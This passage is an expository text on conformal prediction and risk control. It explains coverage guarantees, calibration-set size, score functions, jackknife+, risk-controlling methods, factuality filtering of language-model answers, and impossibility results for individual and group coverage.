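Ties can only raise the coverage. Breaking ties at random makes all ranks equally likely again, and the set still contains every true answer of rank *k* or lower, along with some tied answers of higher rank. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage exceeds the upper bound by no more than the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. If every answer has the same score, the set always contains every answer.

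The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the *n* calibration cases. With ten calibration scores, the ninth smallest covers 90% of the calibration cases but only 9/11, or 82%, of new cases. The formula gives the tenth, which covers 91% of new cases.

The proof holds however good the model is and wherever its training data came from, so an engineer can train a model in a simulator and calibrate it on the road. But the calibration cases must not influence the score function, just as test cases must not influence training. An engineer can break this rule without noticing by training two models and keeping the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. This voids the guarantee, and explaining why is an exercise in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook. Choosing between models requires separate data.

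### Coverage with the calibration set at hand

The 90% guarantee is marginal, so the share of future cases that the engineer's one threshold covers (the realised coverage) may be higher or lower than 90%.

If the data are i.i.d. and the scores have a continuous distribution, the realised coverage follows a known law. Let F(t) be the share of future scores that are at most *t*, so that the realised coverage is F(q). Applying F to a randomly drawn score gives a number that is uniformly distributed between zero and one. F(q) is therefore the *k*-th smallest of *n* independent uniform numbers, which has the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k), whatever the data and the model. Its mean is k/(n + 1), as in the proof above. When (n + 1)α is a whole number, its standard deviation is

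√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

| Calibration cases, α = 0.1 | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage exceeded by 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 percentage points | 20% | 77% |
| 99 | 3.0 | 6% | 85% |
| 999 | 0.95 | under 0.001% | 88.4% |
| 9,999 | 0.30 | practically zero | 89.5% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) reports that with 30 cases, there is a 15% chance of coverage below 85% and a 4% chance of coverage below 80%. An engineer with such a small set cannot tell from the threshold alone whether the draw was lucky.

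Small calibration sets are common in engineering, even when the whole dataset is large. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) discusses surrogate models, which are fast approximations to slow physical simulations. An aircraft designer may want a separate error margin for each region of the airframe but may have only a few data points for some regions. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues argue that the average guarantee then has little relevance, and they propose a guarantee for the single predictor the engineer has built.

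One way to get such a guarantee is to use a score of higher rank. The engineer takes the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is the smallest rank for which a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) variable falls below 1 − α with probability at most δ. With 999 cases, α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th. With 19 cases no rank is high enough, because even the largest score has a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) of covering less than 90% of future cases. At least 29 cases are needed, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. This is another instance of the rule of three, since 3/29 is about 10%.

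Simple formulas also bound the shortfall in coverage. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the realised coverage is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − e^(−2nγ²). *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) proves a bound that is tighter when α is small. With 10,000 calibration cases, α = 1% and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows a miss rate of up to 2.2% and Duchi's bound 1.3%. The exact Beta calculation gives 1.2%, so an engineer who needs only one threshold needs neither bound. The bounds are useful because similar proofs give guarantees for many groups at once.

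### One miss in a million

For very small α, the formula for *k* can give a rank that does not exist. If (n + 1)(1 − α) is greater than *n*, then *k* is *n* + 1, but there are only *n* scores. The threshold is then infinite, and the set contains every possible answer. To avoid this, the engineer needs

(n + 1)α ≥ 1, or n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The engineer needs at least nine calibration cases for a tolerance of 10%, and at least 999,999 for a tolerance of one in a million. With fewer, the distance interval runs from minus infinity to infinity, and the set of road users contains every label, however good the model is.

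With 999,999 cases, the threshold is the largest score, so one mislabelled calibration image could make every prediction set enormous. The guarantee also holds only on average, and for 37% of calibration sets the actual miss rate is above one in a million. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most one in a million, the engineer needs about three million cases. A pass-or-fail test with no failures needs the same number, so conformal prediction does not overcome the shortage of data on rare failures.

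### What the score changes

Any score function gives valid coverage, but a poor one gives useless sets. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are random noise. With 1,000 possible labels and α = 0.1, the set would then be a random selection of about 900 labels. It would contain the true label 90% of the time but give the user no information about which label is correct.

The absolute error is a reasonable score, but it gives every interval the same width. Distance estimates are usually less accurate for vehicles further away, so an interval of plus or minus 1.4 metres may be needlessly wide at 10 metres and far too narrow at 100. A simple remedy is to divide the error by σ(x), an estimate of its typical size for that input. The interval becomes f(x) ± q·σ(x), which is wider for inputs with larger estimated errors but always symmetric about f(x).

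Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) introduced in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, drops the symmetry as well. Instead of one prediction, the model learns two: a value L(x) that the answer should fall below 5% of the time and a value U(x) that it should exceed 5% of the time. Training can achieve this with a lopsided loss. For the upper value, guessing too low by some amount costs 19 times as much as guessing too high by the same amount, so the best guess is one with 95% of the answers below it. The resulting interval has no guarantee, and Romano and colleagues found that intervals from neural networks can contain the answer much less often than they should. Calibration corrects this with the score

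s(x, y) = max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)}.

The score is the distance from *y* to the nearer end of the interval, positive if *y* lies outside and negative if inside. The final interval runs from L(x) − q to U(x) + q, so a positive *q* widens intervals that were too narrow and a negative *q* narrows intervals that were too wide.

In a simulation whose noise varied with the input, Romano and colleagues compared the three scores at a target of 90%. All three covered 91 to 92% of the test cases. The average interval length was 2.91 with the absolute error, 2.86 with the scaled error and 1.99 with CQR. CQR also gave shorter intervals than the competing methods across eleven real datasets. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that CQR typically gave shorter intervals than another way of combining conformal prediction with quantile regression.

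Romano and colleagues also show how to calibrate the two ends of the interval separately, which is useful when one kind of error is more dangerous. A driver is in more danger if the vehicle ahead is closer than the near end of the interval than if it is beyond the far end. The engineer could allow misses in 1% of cases on the near side and 9% on the far side, provided there are at least 99 calibration cases for the 1% limit.

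For classification, the score based on the true label's probability gives the smallest sets on average. But Angelopoulos and Bates warn that these sets tend to contain the right label too rarely in hard cases and too often in easy ones. Suppose a label needs a probability of at least 15% to be included, and an image is so blurred that the classifier gives ten labels about 10% each. The set is then empty, so it can't contain the right label. Overall coverage can still be 90% if the sets for clear images contain the right label more than 90% of the time.

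*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) proposes a score that spreads coverage more evenly. The score is the sum of the label probabilities from the most likely label down to and including the true one. For the image with a pedestrian at 55%, a cyclist at 30% and a motorcyclist at 10%, the three labels score 0.55, 0.85 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.96, the set contains all three. For the blurred image, it contains nine of the ten labels, which shows the user that the classification is very uncertain.

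A very clear image causes a different problem. If "pedestrian" has a probability of 97%, its score is above the threshold and the set is empty. Always keeping the most likely label solves this and can only raise the coverage. Alternatively, the score can include only a random fraction of the label's own probability. In the notation of *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), it is

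s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u·π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the classifier's probability for *y*, ρ(x, y) is the total probability of the labels ranked above it, and *u* is a random number between zero and one. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, this score would give the smallest sets that have the chosen coverage for every input.

Even exact coverage on each image is a questionable goal for an accurate classifier. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) points out that a perfect classifier could have 90% coverage on each image only by returning the right label nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise, which would discard correct answers at random. The paper suggests checking instead that sets of every size contain the right label often enough, so that a user can trust a set of one label as much as a set of five.

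### Avoiding the split

The model cannot learn from the cases in the calibration set. If labels are scarce, the engineer has to choose between a worse model, which makes the intervals wider, and a smaller calibration set, which makes the coverage less predictable. Several methods use all the data for both training and calibration, but they need more computation or give a weaker guarantee.

Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, tests each possible answer. For a new input *x* and a candidate *y*, the engineer adds (x, y) to the *n* labelled cases, trains the model on all *n* + 1 and computes a score for each. The candidate stays in the set if its score is at most the *k*-th smallest of the other *n* scores. When the candidate is the true answer, training has treated the new case like the others, so the rank argument applies and the coverage is at least 1 − α. The guarantee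 requires a training procedure that ignores the order of the data, which rules out giving more weight to later cases.

The drawback is the amount of training. For 1,000 new inputs and 100 candidate values each, the engineer must train 100,000 models. Shortcuts exist for linear regression and a few related methods, but this much training is impractical for a large neural network.

Full conformal prediction also lacks a general guarantee for the dataset at hand. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for continuously varying inputs, there is a score function with which the realised coverage is zero for nearly a fraction α of datasets. Coverage averaged over all datasets is still 1 − α, but with one of the bad datasets the prediction sets would never contain the right answer. They constructed this score for the proof, and ordinary scores may behave much better. No Beta law describes how coverage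 varies across datasets for these scores, so the variation has to be measured. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) measures it by finding the size of the split calibration set that would give the same spread of coverage.

The jackknife takes less computation. The engineer trains *n* models, each with a different case left out, and records each model's error on the case it was not trained on. These errors are a fair test because no model has seen the case on which it is tested. The plain jackknife then trains one more model on all the data and adds a margin on either side of its prediction, equal to the 90% quantile of the recorded errors. This usually works, but *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that its coverage can fall to zero, because the errors come from models trained on *n* − 1 cases and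 the prediction comes from a model trained on *n*. In the paper's counterexample, the training algorithm always does worse with *n* cases than with *n* − 1. A more realistic failure is least-squares regression with about as many input variables as cases, where removing a single case can change the predictions a lot.

Their jackknife+ removes the mismatch by using the same *n* models for the new prediction. Model fᵢ is trained without case *i*, and Rᵢ is its absolute error on that case. Each model gives a low value fᵢ(x) − Rᵢ and a high value fᵢ(x) + Rᵢ for the new input. The interval runs from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest low value to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest high value, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 19 cases and α = 0.1, these are the second smallest low value and the 18th smallest high value.

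For exchangeable data and any training algorithm that ignores their order, jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1 − 2α. Barber and colleagues construct examples in which the coverage comes close to this limit, so no proof could remove the factor of two. In practice the coverage is usually close to 1 − α. An engineer who needs proven coverage of 90% has to set α to 5% and will probably get intervals that cover about 95%. The more cautious jackknife-minmax runs the interval from the lowest of the *n* predictions minus the margin to the highest plus the margin. This restores the guarantee of 1 − α but tends to make the intervals too wide.

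When training *n* models is impractical, CV+ divides the data into *K* parts and trains *K* models, leaving out a different part each time. The table compares the methods for α = 0.1, 1,000 labelled cases and 1,000 new inputs, with 100 candidate values per input for full conformal prediction.

| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed coverage | Usual coverage, according to Barber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
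| Split conformal | 1 | 90% | about 90% |
| Full conformal | 100,000 | 90% | about 90%, higher if the model overfits |
| Jackknife | 1,001 | none | about 90%, lower if the model is unstable |
| Jackknife+ | 1,000 | 80% | about 90% |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1,000 | 90% | above 90% |
| CV+ with ten parts | 10 | 78% | about 90% or slightly above |

Barber and colleagues recommend jackknife+ as a replacement for the ordinary jackknife. Jackknife+ suits problems with a few hundred expensive measurements and a model that trains in seconds. For a large network in a safety-critical product, split conformal prediction is easier to defend. It needs one training run, its guarantee applies to the fixed model the engineers tested, and they can use the Beta distribution to calculate how far coverage may fall short of the chosen rate. With jackknife+, the product would have to run all *n* models for every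 prediction.

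## Controlling other kinds of loss

Conformal prediction limits how often a set misses the right answer, but this is often the wrong error to limit. Suppose a model marks the pixels of a colonoscopy image that belong to a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. If the set has to contain the whole polyp, missing one pixel at its edge counts the same as missing all of it, so the system has to mark a lot of healthy tissue to reach 90% coverage. A doctor would probably rather limit the share of the polyp that the system misses.

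A similar problem arises with text, because a question can have countless good answers. A set of candidate answers is therefore of little use, and the aim is to keep false claims out of the answer given. Mistakes can also differ in severity. In an example from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), leaving stroke out of the possible diagnoses for a brain scan has a loss of 100, while leaving out "normal" has a loss of 0.1.

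In each case the engineer chooses a loss and a setting λ, where a higher λ makes the system more cautious. For the polyp, raising λ could mean also marking pixels with a lower estimated probability. The engineer then uses the calibration set to find a value of λ whose risk R(λ), the expected loss on new data, is at most α.

### An upper confidence bound on the risk

Bates and colleagues' method, risk-controlling prediction sets, requires that a higher λ only ever adds to the set and that a larger set never has a higher loss. The most cautious setting must have no risk at all, as when the system marks every pixel. For each setting, the engineer computes the average loss R̂(λ) on *n* calibration cases and an upper bound R⁺(λ) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The method selects the smallest λ for which R⁺ is below α at that setting and at every more cautious one. With Hoeffding's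 inequality and losses between zero and one, this is the smallest λ with

R̂(λ) < α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If the data are i.i.d., the selected setting λ̂ satisfies P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ. This is a calibration-conditional guarantee.

Searching through many settings does not require a larger margin, unlike searching through a list of models, because the risk can only fall as λ rises. At some setting λ*, the true risk is exactly α. The method can select a less cautious setting only if the bound at λ* is below α, and therefore wrong. This happens with probability at most δ, however many settings the engineer tries.

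Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary here too. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound for pass-or-fail losses and a bound based on betting for other losses between zero and one. The betting bound tests each candidate value of the risk by imagining a gambler who bets that the losses will be lower. If the candidate value is the true risk, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a δ chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 1/δ. The bound is the smallest candidate value at which the gambler reaches that multiple. It is much tighter when the losses vary little.

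As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for a risk of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and 10,000 for 0.1%. These sample sizes are optimistic for pass-or-fail losses. After 10 failures in 10,000 cases, the 90% upper bound is 0.15%, about 1.5 times the observed rate of 0.1%.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, drop the confidence level and limit the average instead. If no loss can exceed B, their method selects the smallest λ for which

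(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average loss over *n* + 1 cases if the new case has the largest possible loss. For exchangeable data, the expected loss on the new case is then at most α, though this guarantee is only marginal. If the loss is one for a miss and zero otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

Suppose there are 200 calibration cases, the losses lie between 0 and 1, and α is 0.05. The condition becomes

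R̂(λ) ≤ (201 × 0.05 − 1)/200 = 0.04525,

so the engineer selects the least cautious setting with an average calibration loss of at most 4.5%.

The correction is much smaller than the one a confidence bound requires. The table shows the highest average calibration loss that each rule accepts for α = 5%, where the upper bounds use 95% confidence.

| Calibration cases | Conformal risk control | Exact binomial bound (pass-or-fail losses) | Hoeffding's bound |
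|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.5% | 2.0% | none |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 4.99% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Conformal risk control can accept more because its guarantee is weaker. The confidence bound is more useful to an engineer who deploys one fixed threshold for years, because an unlucky calibration set would affect every later case.

An experiment on polyp images shows the difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues pooled 1,781 images from five public collections, calibrated on 1,000 of them and measured the share of polyp pixels missed in the other 781. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits with a limit of α = 10%. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, though part of that spread comes from the choice of test images. Random splitting also makes the calibration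 and test images exchangeable, so the experiment doesn't test performance at a new hospital. The average also doesn't show whether the system misses more in some patients than in others, which group-wise risk control addresses.

Controlling severe losses requires more calibration data. In the brain-scan example, B is 100, so limiting the average loss to α = 0.5 requires at least 199 cases, even if none of them has any loss. With fewer cases, B/(n + 1) alone exceeds α.

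### When more caution can increase the loss

The proof of conformal risk control compares the selected setting λ̂ with λ′, the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases is at most α. The engineer could find λ′ only by knowing the new case's loss. Since λ′ does not depend on which case is the new one, exchangeability implies that the new case's expected loss at λ′ is at most α. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with B, the worst possible, which can only make the selected setting more cautious, so λ̂ ≥ λ′. The proof also requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Under that condition, the new case's loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ′, so its expected loss is also at most α.

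Many useful losses can rise as a system becomes more cautious. For example, suppose a text contains nine true claims and one false one. If a cautious filter removes five of the true claims, the share of false claims rises from 10% to 20%.

A simple counterexample shows how badly the rule can then fail. A system has 1,000 settings, and at each of them the loss is one for a random 30% of cases and zero for the rest, independently of the other settings. One further setting, the most cautious, never has any loss. With 20 calibration cases and α = 10%, the rule accepts the first setting that has a loss on at most one case. Each of the 1,000 settings has a 0.76% chance of passing, but at least one almost certainly will. The expected loss is therefore about 30%, three times the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that in other examples the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum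 loss B.

With 200 calibration cases, the chance that any of the thousand bad settings would pass is below one in ten million. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, turn this observation into a general guarantee. For i.i.d. data, *m* settings and a final setting whose risk is at most α, the expected loss exceeds α by no more than

B·√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

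For 100 settings and losses up to one, that is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 with 10,000. To keep the risk below 10% with 1,000 cases, the engineer would aim for 4.4% and need a final setting at least that safe. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, this rule's excess shrinks no faster than √(ln m / n).

### Testing every setting

Learn-then-test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learn then Test*, allows the loss to rise and fall in any way. It starts from the hypothesis that a setting is unsafe, R(λ) > α, and asks whether the calibration data refute it. The evidence is a p-value, a number that has at most a probability *u* of being *u* or less if the hypothesis is true. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple formula for losses between zero and one:

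p = e^(−2n(α − R̂)²) if R̂ < α, and p = 1 otherwise.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ equally among the N settings, as the finite-class bound did with a list of models, and accepts only settings with p ≤ δ/N. For i.i.d. data, the probability is at least 1 − δ that all accepted settings have a risk of at most α. The engineer can therefore choose any of them, including the one that performs best on the same calibration data.

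If a setting has an average loss of 5% on 1,000 cases and α is 10%, its p-value is e^(−5), or 0.7%. That is low enough for a single test at 95% confidence, but with 100 settings the Bonferroni limit is 0.05%, so a setting needs an average loss below about 3.8% to pass.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The engineer orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually starting with the one most likely to be safe, and tests each at the full level δ until one fails. An unsafe setting can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example, an average loss of 6.1% is now low enough, provided that all earlier settings passed. The guarantee holds even if the order is bad, but the search may then stop before it reaches a useful setting.

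The method can also limit several risks at once by using the largest of their p-values for each setting. In one experiment, an image classifier had to reject at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar and miss the right label in at most 1% of those it accepted. With 8,000 calibration images and δ = 10%, one version of the method exceeded a limit in 10% of trials, the maximum allowed. It also rejected over 99% of images from a different collection, but the method does not guarantee that rate, and other unfamiliar images may be harder to detect.

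### Stability instead of a falling loss

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) keeps the guarantee on the average loss but replaces the condition on the loss with a condition on the procedure that selects the setting. Given *n* + 1 cases, each is left out in turn, the procedure selects a setting from the other *n*, and the setting's loss is measured on the case left out. The procedure is β-stable if the average of these losses is, in expectation, at most β higher than the average loss of a reference procedure that sees all *n* + 1 cases.

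If the data are exchangeable, neither procedure depends on the order of the data, and the reference procedure's expected loss is at most α − β, then the real procedure's expected loss on a new case is at most α. Conformal risk control has β = 0 when the loss never increases as the procedure becomes more cautious, so the original guarantee is a special case of this one.

The engineer now has to justify a value of β. For a smooth loss, Angelopoulos proves that β = L/(s(n + 1)), where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the setting and s is the minimum slope of the average loss where it falls through α. The average loss must also stay well above α at less cautious settings, or removing one case could make the procedure jump to a completely different setting. These conditions must hold for almost every dataset the engineer might have drawn, and a single calibration set can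 provide evidence of this but cannot prove it. For an arbitrary bounded loss and a fixed grid of settings, the engineer needs only i.i.d. data and one setting with no loss, but the excess risk then shrinks only at a rate of about 1/√n.

The most practical case is a classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. To keep the error rate among its answers below α, the engineer can use a loss of one for a wrong answer, zero for a right answer and α for no answer. A higher threshold removes wrong answers, which lowers this loss, but it also removes right ones, which raises it. Angelopoulos shows that

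β = 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places by which the threshold moves, in a ranking of the cases by confidence, when one case is left out. With 1,000 cases, α = 10% and an average K of five, β is 0.9 percentage points. If the classifier answers only half the time, the error rate among its answers can exceed α by twice that.

K is small when the classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. It can be large when the error rate stays close to α over a wide range of thresholds. Angelopoulos suggests estimating K's average by resampling the calibration data, which is practical but makes the final figure an estimate rather than a proven limit. Losses can also rise with caution when engineers decide how far an AI agent may depart from a trusted way of acting, which is the problem conformal policy control addresses.

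### Rare and very large losses

Two systems can have the same average loss but pose very different dangers. Suppose one has a loss of 0.05 on every case, while the other has a loss of 0 on 95% of cases and 1 on the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.05. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) therefore bounds quantiles of the loss, using the sorted calibration losses and not just their mean.

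Two measures from finance are common. The value at risk at 90% is the loss that 90% of cases do not exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 90% is the average loss over the worst 10% of cases. Both are 0.05 for the first system. For the second system, the value at risk is zero because the large losses are too rare to affect it, but the CVaR is 0.5.

Value at risk is easy to control with the methods above. The engineer counts a case as a failure if its loss exceeds a chosen limit, such as missing more than 30% of a polyp, and controls the failure rate. CVaR also depends on how large the worst losses are, so it needs a bound on the whole upper part of the loss distribution.

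In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) obtain an upper bound on the CVaR of a given number of future losses. They use the *n* calibration losses to divide the range of possible losses into *n* + 1 intervals. If the data are i.i.d. and there are no ties, every way of distributing the future losses among these intervals is equally likely. They draw many such distributions at random, replace each future loss with the upper end of its interval and compute the CVaR for each distribution. The upper bound is the 1 − δ quantile of the results. As with risk-controlling prediction sets, using this bound to select a setting requires a loss that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious.

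Shi and colleagues tested the method on photographs containing several kinds of object, with the share of missed labels as the loss. They used 200 photographs for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the test 1,000 times. Their method needed 3.3 labels per photograph on average to control the CVaR, compared with 6.8 for the better of two earlier methods with exact guarantees. A method based on a large-sample approximation met the limit in only 84% of trials, too few for the required confidence.

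None of these methods can detect a tail that is missing from the calibration data. If none of 200 calibration cases has a large loss, the rule of three still allows 1.5% of future cases to have the maximum loss. The average loss over the worst 1% could then equal the maximum, so no 95% confidence bound that holds for every distribution can be lower than the maximum.

The engineer also has to know the maximum possible loss. Bates and colleagues show that if losses have no limit, no useful upper bound on their average is possible without some other assumption about their distribution. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million adds one to the average loss, but a calibration set of ordinary size will almost never include such a loss.

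### Removing false claims from a language model's answers

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies split conformal prediction to text by making answers less specific. The system breaks an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and removes those below a threshold. The loss is one if any remaining claim is false and zero otherwise.

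To set the threshold, they find for each calibration answer the lowest value that removes every false claim. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the third is false. Its threshold must be just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim with a score of 0.4. With 99 calibration answers and α = 20%, the final threshold is the 80th smallest of these values. If the questions are exchangeable, a new answer then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claim. An answer from which the system has removed every claim counts as containing no false claim.

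Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4. On FActScore, a test of factual accuracy in longer texts, the share of answers without an error rose from 30% to 80%. It rose from 78% to 93% on short factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. They report that the filtered answers kept most of their claims. One filtered answer in five on FActScore still contained an error, which is too many for safety-critical use without further checks.

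Poor confidence scores only make the filter remove more true claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) train the scoring function so that the filter keeps more of the text. They also let the guaranteed probability vary between answers, so the system can give a weaker guarantee for a hard question instead of deleting nearly the whole answer. The user then has to read the stated probability along with the answer.

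Mistakes in judging which calibration claims are true are more serious. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee holds for any judge, whether an expert or an automatic fact checker, but it covers only errors that this judge would find. If the judge overlooks false claims, the threshold will be too low. The true rate of answers with an error can then be as high as α plus the rate of filtered answers that contain an error but pass the judge. People can estimate the second rate by checking a random sample of the filtered answers that passed. If they find no error in 300 of them, the rate could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, and the engineer has to add this to α.

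The guarantee also covers only what remains in the text. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) formally states the criterion, which requires each claim, taken on its own, to follow from the truth. A filtered proof can therefore pass even if it lacks a necessary step. Medical advice can pass after the filter has removed a true warning about a dangerous drug interaction, because the loss does not count omissions. An engineer who wants to prevent such omissions has to include them in the loss, which may then rise as the filter removes more claims.

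## Guarantees for individuals and for groups

A method with a 90% marginal guarantee can still fail for every patient in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Suppose a hospital predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. For nine patients in ten, the prediction is off by at most 5 mmHg. The rest have a kidney condition, and their predictions are always off by more. Split conformal prediction sets one threshold for everyone, here about 5 mmHg, so its intervals contain the true value for almost all patients without the condition and almost none with it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a doctor's forecasts are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25.

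### Why no method can cover every input

A guarantee for each input would rule this out. But Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that, if inputs vary continuously, any method that offers such a guarantee for every distribution must return intervals of infinite average length. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a stronger version, that at every input the prediction set must contain each conceivable answer with probability at least 1 − α. For example, a 90% interval for the change in blood pressure would have to include a drop of a million mmHg at least 90% of the time.

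The proof plants a single strange patient in the population.

1. Take any distribution P of patients, any input x and any answer y, however absurd.
2. Define a second distribution P′. With probability 1 − ε it draws a patient from P, and with probability ε it returns a patient with input x and answer y.
3. Under P, the chance of drawing exactly x is zero, so under P′ every patient with input x has the answer y. To cover that input, the set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
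4. A dataset of *n* patients from P′ contains no planted patient with probability at least 1 − nε, and it then looks just like a dataset from P. Under P, too, the set at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
5. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the probability is at least 1 − α.

With 1,000 patients and an ε of one in a billion, the planted patient has at most a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the data. The method cannot detect whether such a patient exists, so it has to allow for one at every input. This makes the sets useless even for well-behaved distributions. A method that ignored the data and returned every answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would do just as well.

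The argument fails if the inputs take only a few values, because the calibration data then contain many cases with the same input. It also fails if the engineer assumes a smooth distribution, because that assumption rules out the planted patient and lets data from one patient inform predictions for similar patients. Barber and colleagues note that methods based on this assumption approach the right coverage at each input as the data grow, but do not guarantee it for a finite sample.

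### Individual probabilities and treatment effects

Sometimes a doctor wants to know a patient's risk of a stroke, rather than whether the stroke will happen. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked how precisely a distribution-free method can bound this probability. The interval only had to contain the true probability for 90% of patients on average, not for each one. Even so, the intervals cannot shrink to zero length as data accumulate. If every patient's true risk is 10%, Barber's formula gives a 90% interval an average length of at least 50 percentage points, however large the dataset. If every patient's risk is 50%, the minimum is 90 points.

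No two patients have exactly the same inputs, so each record gives a single yes-or-no outcome for its input. A population in which everybody has a 10% risk of stroke therefore produces the same kind of data as one in which a tenth of patients are certain to have a stroke (a risk of 100%) and the rest are certain not to (a risk of 0%), in a pattern too fine for any dataset to reveal. The interval for a patient's risk has to allow for both populations and for everything in between.

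A parametric model or a smoothness assumption also avoids this limit, but relying on smoothness can require a lot of data. Barber cites the standard result that the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)), where *n* is the number of data points, *d* is the number of input variables and β measures smoothness. With ten variables and β = 1, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. Estimating risk for groups takes less data. For example, with enough patients we can check whether about 10% of those assigned a 10% risk have a stroke, without assuming any smoothness.

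Individual treatment effects are harder still, because the effect on one patient is the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it, and nobody observes both. The standard assumptions are that, among patients with the same inputs, the choice of treatment does not depend on the outcomes they would have, and that every patient has some chance of either option. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, proved that any interval that covers a new patient's effect at the chosen rate for every distribution these assumptions permit has infinite expected length, even if the coverage is only an average over patients.

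Their proof fills in the missing outcomes so that every patient's effect is exactly *y*, which is possible for any number *y*. The completed records may imply that the choice of treatment depended on the outcomes, which the assumptions forbid. But with continuous inputs, finite data cannot distinguish this from a permitted choice that depended on fine details of the inputs. The interval must therefore allow for every *y*.

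When the treatment probabilities are known, as in a randomised trial, an engineer can build a 95% interval for a patient's outcome with the drug and another for the outcome without it. Subtracting one from the other gives an interval that covers the drug's effect with at least 90% probability. Tao and colleagues note that this interval is often very wide. They get narrower intervals by assuming that each outcome is an average for the patient's inputs plus an error unrelated to those inputs, and that a patient's two outcomes are independent given the inputs. The coverage of these intervals approaches the target in large samples. Data cannot confirm the second assumption, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient.

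Tao and colleagues also show how an invalid method can fall short of its intended coverage, using an example in which both outcomes are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. For a patient in the study, one outcome is known and only the other is uncertain, while for a new patient both are uncertain. A shortcut that carries the 90% intervals for study patients over to new patients covers only 75.5% of effects, however large the study. Lei and Candès, who proposed the shortcut in 2021, had already pointed out that it has no formal guarantee, and they also offered an exact method.

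### Separate calibration for each group

Guarantees are easier to give for groups than for individuals because a calibration set can contain many members of a group. If the engineer defines non-overlapping groups in advance, each group can have its own threshold, computed from its own calibration cases. When all the data are exchangeable, the members of each group are too, so the usual proof applies within each group. This method is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003.

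A guarantee for each group requires enough calibration cases from that group. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare blood disorder. A calibration set of 1,000 patients then contains ten of them on average. At α = 10%, the method needs at least nine. There is a one-in-three chance that the calibration set contains fewer, in which case the prediction sets for this group include every possible answer. Even with exactly ten, there is an 11% chance that coverage in the group is below 80%.

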